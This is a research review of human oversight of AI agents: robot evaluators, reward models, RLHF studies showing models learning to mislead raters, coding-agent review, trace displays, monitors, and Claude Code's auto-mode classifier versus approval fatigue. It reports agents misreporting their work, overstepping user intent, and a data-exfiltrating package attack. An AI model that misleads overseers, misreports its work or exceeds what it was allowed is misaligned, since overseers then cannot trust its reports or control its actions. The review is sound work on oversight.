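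Ji and Chen's remedy gives some idea of how much useful information the scores held. They compared a person's scores only within windows of about 5 seconds, because the person's standard should hardly change in that time. Each window contained 10 scores, or 45 pairs, and they treated differences below 5% of the scale as ties. They then trained a reward model on these pairs for each evaluator.

For the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, this produced better agents than training on the raw scores. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than the raw scores in the treasure hunt. The best results came from letting the 50 reward models vote on each pair. In the treasure hunt and in hide-and-seek, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with an expert-designed reward. The evaluators were poor at keeping to a fixed scale, but their scores were still a good guide to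 which of two recent moments was better.

Inattention may be easier to deal with. For *RobotArena ∞* (2025), Jangir, Zhang and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers watched side-by-side videos of two policies attempting the same task in a simulated copy of a real scene, without knowing which policy was which. They had to describe in writing what each robot did before choosing between them. The researchers found that this requirement made the workers' choices more accurate, but they don't give a figure for the improvement.

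Workers also had to pass a quiz by judging at least 8 of 10 pairs correctly. The quiz pairs had obvious differences, so passing says little about how well someone judges a close pair. But screening out people who fail on obvious pairs may be worth more than it seems. Cao and colleagues tested what wrong answers do to training by replacing the human rater with a program, in a task where a simulated arm presses a button:

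| How the program answered | Success with a standard method | Success with their method and a simple starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily, with most errors on close pairs | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Wrongly on 10% of pairs, easy or hard | 16.0% | 98.8% |
| Wrongly on 15% of pairs, easy or hard | 2.3% | 46.0% |

The comparison between rows is rough because the first row uses a different standard method and a shorter training run than the other two. Still, the results are consistent with the preference formula being sensitive to mistakes on obvious pairs. The paper's own method does better because it starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses people's choices only to correct it. It therefore depends less on the rater, but someone has to be able to write a sensible starting reward.

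The workers' choices in *RobotArena ∞* ranked six policies in the same order as an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is encouraging but a loose test, because two judges can disagree about many individual videos and still rank six policies the same way. The AI judge also had an advantage, because it received the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. Its scores matched people's scores more closely with this information, which suggests that people could see much of it in the videos.

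### Speed, viewpoint and number of joints

None of the studies reported here tests whether people judge robots less well as the robots move faster or coordinate more joints. None varies the playback speed, camera angle, clip length or number of joints and measures how the raters' accuracy changes. Atreya and colleagues point out that their approach makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, because evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes.

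Researchers could test this directly by recording runs with known faults, showing the videos to people at several speeds and from several angles, and counting the faults that people miss. Until someone does this, the claim that people's judgment gets worse at certain speeds and angles rests on indirect evidence.

The 2017 cases of Qbert and the robot hand suggest that the length and angle of a clip affect how well people judge behavior, but the researchers inferred the raters' difficulty from what the agents learned and did not measure it. The evidence about force is stronger, but it concerns what raters can see rather than how skilled they are, since force isn't visible in video at any speed. Some robotics benchmarks therefore measure force, jerk and collisions separately.

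The number of joints may matter less than it first appears, because people watch what happens to the cup rather than following each joint separately. In 2017 they had no trouble recognizing a backflip as a single movement. But extra joints do add more ways for two runs to differ without any visible difference in the result.

The good results for human raters also come from fairly easy conditions. The arm in *RoboArena* had seven joints and a gripper, it mostly worked on tabletop tasks, and the policies often hesitated or froze. High agreement among raters watching a slow arm move a cup is weak evidence that they would agree as well about a fast robot using two hands.

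### Can models do the watching?

Human judgment is expensive, so roboticists have started to build models that evaluate robots in people's place. An embodied reward model takes a video and a written task and scores each moment of the video. It does the same job as the reward model in ordinary RLHF, except that its developers want it to work across many tasks. Roboticists can use the scores to train a robot or to help it choose between possible actions.

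Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three leading models of this kind on robot runs from *RoboArena*:

- **ReWind** learned from recordings of successful runs, plus artificial failures made by altering those recordings.
- **GVL** asks a general-purpose AI model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5, to analyze the frames and score the robot's progress.
- **Dopamine** is a model for images and text that its developers trained further to predict rewards.

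The researchers took pairs of runs that an evaluator had scored differently for progress, and checked whether each model put them in the same order. Guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on a little over 60% for turning objects and pouring. When the robot had to use a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser, agreement was between 52% and 62%, so the weakest model was barely better than chance.

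Tian and colleagues rely mainly on examples to show in which direction the models erred, since these figures don't show it. They told a robot to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another video, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate while pouring them, and the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The models seem to reward anything that looks like progress, including unsafe or careless behavior that a person would mark down.

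Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures. Failures on real hardware are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard the recordings of them. Altered recordings of successes are a poor substitute because real robots fail in ways these recordings don't resemble.

To test this explanation, the researchers added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining any of the models. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing or pushing objects. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included an example of how the reward should change from moment to moment during a bad run. The examples came from the same tasks that GVL then scored, so the gains may be smaller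 on a task for which nobody has recorded a failure. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may be more accurate even without examples.

Written descriptions apparently failed because GVL had trouble recognizing a drop in a video, not because it lacked the idea that dropping things is bad. Guan and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024 with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. It caught 69% of the undesirable behaviors in their videos, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid, mainly because it described events that hadn't happened. When the researchers gave it feedback on whether each event had occurred, more than 98% of the remaining criticisms were valid.

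One objection to Tian and colleagues' explanation is that the models lack information about force, touch and sound. The researchers reply that people judge these behaviors accurately without that information. This reply works for the lid and the nuts, where the fault is visible in the video. It is weaker as a general answer, because the evaluators in *RoboArena* stood next to the robot, while the models judged from video. The test also treats people's scores as the truth, so if a robot fooled the evaluator and the model in the same way, the model would be counted as correct.

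## Do people catch the mistakes when they review an agent's work?

When people review written answers and programs, researchers can often count the errors they miss, because a question can have a known answer and anyone can run a program against a set of tests. This is harder with robot videos, which rarely come with an independent record of what went wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. In a question-answering task, 35 people saw a model's answer to a question about a long story, along with its supporting argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from small models before and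 after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models built from the judgments of people other than these raters. One was trained on ratings of similar answers and arguments, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

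| Training signal | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but the share of outputs that raters approved rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader check a program part by part. The students fell back on testing, and some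 wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

This looks like deceptive inflation arising from ordinary training, and researchers have often cited it that way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported major bugs. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first 482 during training. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. The model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. In one of the question-answering setups, the critics supplied the full story, used a newer model and added step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy then rose together with the reward. The original team replies that training software often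 cuts inputs short, and that a reward model without the story imitates a rater who has no time to look things up.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and the error rates in the table are still valid measurements of how those people judged those outputs. The critics question whether normal RLHF produces such outputs. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, although the training code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests trains it to pass easy tests, whether or not its code is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

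### Errors that pass the checks

The raters in 2024 judged single answers from models that are now obsolete. People who use a coding agent can question it, edit its work and take as long as they like. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people in this position. Each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible failure: it failed the built-in checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which neither the checks nor a casual look would reveal. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

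People readily spotted the visible failures, though the interface also didn't let them continue until the checks passed. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure reflects this particular set of defects more than it reflects programmers in general.

Almost everyone did some checking beyond the minimum. The researchers coded every message, test and edit to see how far each review got, and the 43 misses break down as follows:

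| How far the review got | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this error, and so might a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to go back to the requirements and ask how each one could fail. Two thirds of the missed mistakes came from reviews in which the reviewer didn't do this.

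Some participants asked the agent to do this thinking for them. *Looks Fine to Me* doesn't measure how well that worked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a command line and found that they almost always check their own work. When a check turned up an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. On average, the agents' final solutions were correct 25 percentage points more often than their first attempts. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' own checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. If an agent reports a problem with its work, the problem is probably there, but a report of no problems is much weaker evidence that the work is right.

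### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a statement that should hold true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of correct AI-written assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore do little to separate good reviews from bad ones.

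Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked works a little better. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average for the silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The rating is useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than people who rated themselves lower.

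Time was a stronger sign of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that gap is the time needed for the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), and may have been reading and thinking. Eye tracking and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviews from poor ones.

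Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. One of the main attractions of coding agents is that they let people produce software they could not have written themselves, but those people are the least able to review it.

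The study also suggests that a visible failure can briefly make people more careful. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as renewed attention that a single success can end, and they call the evidence suggestive. The evidence is thin, partly because the 11 cases come from six people. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that appeared before a round's visible failure, so if the extra care had worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. Much of the drop may be due to chance or to those six people being weaker reviewers.

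There is better evidence that people can learn to review. Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, and their success on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round they aimed their tests better and interpreted them more accurately, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the format probably helped too, and one participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap. People who review an agent's work in an ordinary job seldom learn so quickly what they missed.

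### Does it help to show the steps?

Many agent products show the user a trace of the agent's steps as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and runs code. Its trace includes the plan, every action, periodic summaries and screenshots.

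In the opening study, people used the agent live, with several tasks running at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure. People described the trace as wordy, repetitive and hard to pick up again after looking away. Several had doubts about how the agent was proceeding but decided not to investigate.

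The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the answer's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with a different set of three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

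Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had approached the task reasonably. An agent can follow a reasonable plan and still get one step wrong, and a flowchart shows the plan but not how well the agent carried it out. Process-based oversight therefore helps only if the overseer examines individual steps in enough detail to find the faulty one.

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in a new display. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the runs had wrong answers.

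| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the redesigned display, up from 35 with the original. The published figures work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with each display, so the gain came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. With so few participants, the other differences are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

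A plausible cause of the extra confidence is that the researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account. When the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside it, so participants saw the mistake marked as confirmed. Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

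Other studies are more encouraging about showing the steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people reviewed tasks that an agent had finished. Reviewers succeeded in 1 of 10 sessions when they looked only at the output, 4 of 8 when they looked at the output and the workflow separately, and 11 of 13 when they compared the two. People chose their own approach, so the more careful reviewers may have been the ones who made the comparison. Still, the comparison makes sense, because a mismatch between the output and the steps gives the reviewer a specific place to look.

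*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer display cut the average time eight people took to answer questions about a trace from 145 seconds to 90, and raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. The questions were factual, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had produced. A good display evidently helps people find something they are looking for. But reviewers usually miss an error because they don't know what to look for, and *AgentGUI* did not test whether a clearer display helps in that case.

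Long runs produce too much text for a reviewer to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning research paper, handing work to sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work. Reading them all at a normal speed would take about four months full-time. Any summary short enough to use leaves out nearly all of the run, and someone or something has to decide what goes into it.

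### How developers check agents at work

People in laboratory studies work on a set task, without a deadline from a manager. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee agents on the job. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all the developers used agents several times a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled smaller tasks than they do now.

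Much of the oversight that the developers described takes place before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, forbid certain actions, agree on a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. Reviewing the finished work took up most of the discussion, and the developers had four ways of making it quicker:

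- **Reading the plan instead of the code.** Several treated the plan they had agreed on as a faithful guide to what the agent then did.
- **Relying on tests.** If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct, because reading test results is much easier than reading code.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over changed files, function names and the agent's summary for anything that seemed out of place.
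- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** When the agent used a language or library they didn't know, they often had no means of checking it.

The experiments cast doubt on the assumptions behind these habits. The flowchart results suggest that a sensible plan can reassure people about a flawed run, and a silent defect is by definition one that the tests miss. Several developers said that relying on tests is only as safe as the tests are good, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. People would still need to use judgment when writing the tests, since writing a test that catches the refund error requires the same insight as finding the error.

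The last habit fits the finding that skill matters. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another ran the same request through two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement rules out some errors, but two agents can make the same mistake, just as eight raters can all overrate the same robot video.

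One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes but were strict about code meant for an established product. That seems a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that people can tell in advance which work needs it. Review also gets harder when someone else wrote the code. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a tiny change, something like a font size. And each time an agent fixes a problem, it may alter other parts of the program, so the reviewer has to start again.

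Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more output than anyone can read. The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but they don't measure how many defects get through as a result. The sample is also unusual because it consists of skilled people at well-funded companies, and the researchers expect others to have a harder time.

### Can written reasoning show why an agent acted?

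Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so reading it seems a natural way to find out why they did something. Whether this works depends on how informative and faithful the reasoning is. It is informative if readers learn something useful from it about the agent's behavior that the actions alone don't show. It is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the behavior.

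The text a language model writes probably reveals some of the causes of its mistakes, but not all of them. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. When a problem needs more steps than the model can compute while producing a single token, it usually has to write down intermediate results, so a reader can see where a calculation went wrong. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its output. An action may depend on a detail of the input that the text never mentions, and an explanation may justify a choice the model had already made. Training that rewards text people find convincing can make these explanations match the real causes less closely.

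A model can give a convincing argument for an answer that is unrelated to how it chose that answer. In attempts to reproduce the question-answering results of Wen and colleagues, models trained under the original setup chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question was. One run might produce a model that nearly always answered A, and another a model that nearly always answered B. The models still argued for each answer, and a reader could have found the pattern only by comparing many answers, not by studying the arguments. These were small models with faulty training, so the result doesn't show that the problem is common in current agents.

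The evidence on current agents is patchier. In the tests with broken tools described earlier, agents sometimes invented a reason for withholding a value they didn't have. In the Magentic-UI studies, the log of one run listed three items as added to a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong, and added that the agent sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Mistaken reports like the one about the cart may also be simple errors rather than signs that the agent's stated reasons differ from its real ones.

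Even an accurate explanation may not improve anyone's judgment. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some programmers saw plain-English explanations alongside the assertions, with no overall benefit. An explanation is probably most useful when the agent reports a problem in it, for instance that it couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate, because the reader can then check that. If the explanation mentions no problem, the reader can't tell whether there was none or the agent left it out.

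### Pointing people to the decisions worth checking

If people can't read the whole trace and don't know where to look, another AI system might tell them. Later proposals have AI systems criticize an agent's work or debate whether it is right. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, set a more modest goal for what they call a monitor. It has to find decisions that the agent made without telling the user, and show the evidence, so that the user can decide whether they are acceptable. Their test of such monitors, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

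- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from the description of a software project. The monitor has to find what the code does that the description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions, a rule that could change which model ranks first.
- **SilentSwap** plants five changes in a program that contradict its documentation but pass its existing tests. One change might replace a test for exact matches with a looser test for similar meaning, so that the program's scores no longer mean what users think.
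- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to find the decision that provoked it.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first on the original material and then on the same material organized by fixed rules. The rules sort the code or log into separate behaviors, link related ones, and keep a pointer from each behavior to its source. Because this method uses no AI model, it can't add made-up claims, but the monitor that reads the result still can.

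In the real sessions, monitors that read the original log cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases, compared with 37% to 61% for those that read the organized version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had the best results. On the planted changes, the models differed much more in how well they understood what had changed. Two AI judges scored this from 0 to 1, and with the organized version Kimi K3 scored 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.27. Finding the right lines and understanding them were separate skills. With the organized version, GPT-5.6 Sol located the planted changes much more precisely, but its understanding score did not change.

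The monitors were also less reliable on long logs, where human reviewers most need help. For three of the models, the average share of real sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% on the shortest third of the logs to 42% on the longest third. The organized version raised the share on the longest logs by about 11 percentage points.

Another limitation of FeedbackTrace is that it leaves out defects no user noticed, because it takes users' objections as its standard. SilentSwap partly makes up for this by including planted changes whether or not anyone spotted them, but the researchers and their AI tools chose what to plant.

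The benchmark scores the monitors, not the people who would use them. Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the monitor found that a new method had been allowed a larger search than the old method it beat. In another, the score appeared to improve after samples derived from the validation data, which is set aside for checking a model, got into the training data. Codex disclosed all five problems to the user with the monitor and none without it. An experiment like the one with the 36 programmers could measure whether such warnings lead people to fix a larger share of silent defects, and how many needless warnings people get before they start ignoring them.

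## Can people supervise an agent while it is working?

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a customer database. Someone has to check the action before it runs or interrupt it soon enough to limit the damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watch their agents in real time, and some arithmetic shows why this is hard.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take about 83 minutes, so the agent would have to wait for approval or take some actions unsupervised. These figures are illustrative, and 10 seconds may be too low, because a person can read a short command in that time but often can't work out what it would do to a shared server.

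A reviewer can bring the total down by checking less, or by checking in a different way:

| What the person checks | Attention per hour | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, 10 seconds each | 83 minutes | Whatever a tired or rushed person overlooks |
| A random fifth of the actions | 17 minutes | Four out of five one-off mistakes |
| 25 groups of 20 actions, a minute each | 25 minutes | Mistakes that are hard to see within a group |
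| The tenth of actions that software doesn't pass as harmless | 8 minutes | Harmful actions that the software passes |

Sampling is much better at catching repeated mistakes than one-off ones. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times in the hour, there is about an 89% chance that the sample includes at least one instance. For a disastrous command issued only once, the chance is 20%.

Grouping actions leaves an average of 3 seconds per action, but it can still improve the review if a person can read the actions together. For example, twenty edits to one file become a single list of changes. But the reviewer sees the group only when it is complete, so the agent has to hold back any action it can't undo until then.

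### One dangerous prompt in a routine session

Developers of coding agents are moving toward the last row of the table. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most subscription plans have started in "auto mode" since August 14. In this mode, fixed rules allow some actions, and a classifier (an AI model that labels actions as acceptable or dangerous) decides on the rest in place of the user. To support the change, Anthropic ran an experiment on how well people make these decisions.

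A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, and the rest of the breakdown follows from that:

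| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, people caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so using both together would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. These commands seem to have been hard for people too.

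Testers also got worse as the session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts already approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly may get to their fiftieth prompt more often. Anthropic doesn't report how the study set the position of the dangerous prompt.

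### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer connected to a company's live database has more reason to read each prompt, so 13.6% is probably too low for careful people doing work that matters to them. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would push the figure up.

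The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% despite being useless. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 such actions an hour would be needlessly blocked about twice an hour. These blocks do little harm, since the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

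The same post reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer whether the user meant to allow that, which the user would already know. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

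The company that designed and published the August experiment was justifying a product change. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior, but pointed to the 11% of commands that the classifier allowed and asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a package of outside code comes with instructions to download files before running its tests, and the downloading tool secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command looks routine, so a reviewer who sees only the command has no reason to object.

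Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, though it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade how much harm each had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

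These results are good evidence that the classifier is safer than approving prompts the way people usually do. It is still unclear how the classifier compares with a careful expert on a system the expert knows well.

### What users approve and what they send back

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of the requests deserved a refusal, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The experiment makes carelessness the likelier explanation, because it included a request that everyone should have refused.

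Users treat plans very differently. When Claude Code proposes a plan and asks whether to go ahead, they reject it 39% of the time. They are clearly reading enough of the plans to find things they don't want. But rejecting a plan often means only that the user would prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how reliably users notice a dangerous plan.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks turned off. Requiring approval for every action may be safest in theory, but it wears people out, and some respond by turning the checks off entirely.

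In Anthropic's usage study from February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

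That is plausible, but at least part of the increase could simply be because interrupting is the only way to object to an agent that doesn't stop for approval. The study also doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

Most turns are too short for anyone's attention to wander. The median lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Agents now run for much longer, but it's probably still true that people watch many short runs and hardly anyone sits through the long ones.

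People also appear to be less involved in harder tasks. In agents that developers build on Anthropic's models, 87% of the actions in very simple tasks have some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Why attention fades

Operators of automated factories and aircraft faced this problem long before there were AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Better automation leaves the operator less prepared to take over, because they get little practice at the job while the machine is working, and the failures that remain are the unusual ones that the designers didn't foresee.

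Watching is also hard in itself. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It affects motivated people too, and Bainbridge concluded that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for much longer than half an hour when very little happens.

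Complacency is a different problem, and it can affect someone who is wide awake. A person who has seen a system work correctly hundreds of times checks it less, which is often a sensible use of time. But the system's record in ordinary cases may be weak evidence of how it behaves in an unusual one.

A person who has stopped following the work also needs time to catch up before they can do anything useful. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured this delay in 26 people in a driving simulator, who were prompted at various points to take back control from an automated car. They typically took about 4.6 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest responses in both conditions took more than 20 seconds, in which time a car going 70 miles an hour travels more than a third of a mile.

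None of these requests was urgent, and people react faster in an emergency. But the drivers had an easier task than someone who supervises an agent. The car alerted them when they needed to take over, and they could see the situation by looking at the road. A person who interrupts a coding agent has to notice the problem without an alert, then work out what the agent has done from a long log. That can take minutes, while an agent working at 500 actions an hour takes about eight actions a minute.

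### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people struggle to supervise agents partly because of how agents are currently designed. The user has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe. Agent products generate plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them, then request decisions at times set by the agent's workflow. People therefore rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

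Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a tired user approves any plan that comes with a confident summary. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to write more confident summaries, which encourage people to check even less. The theory of Lang and colleagues predicts something similar, since the agent in their model learns whatever looks best to the overseer. Here, the overseer also gets easier to satisfy over time.

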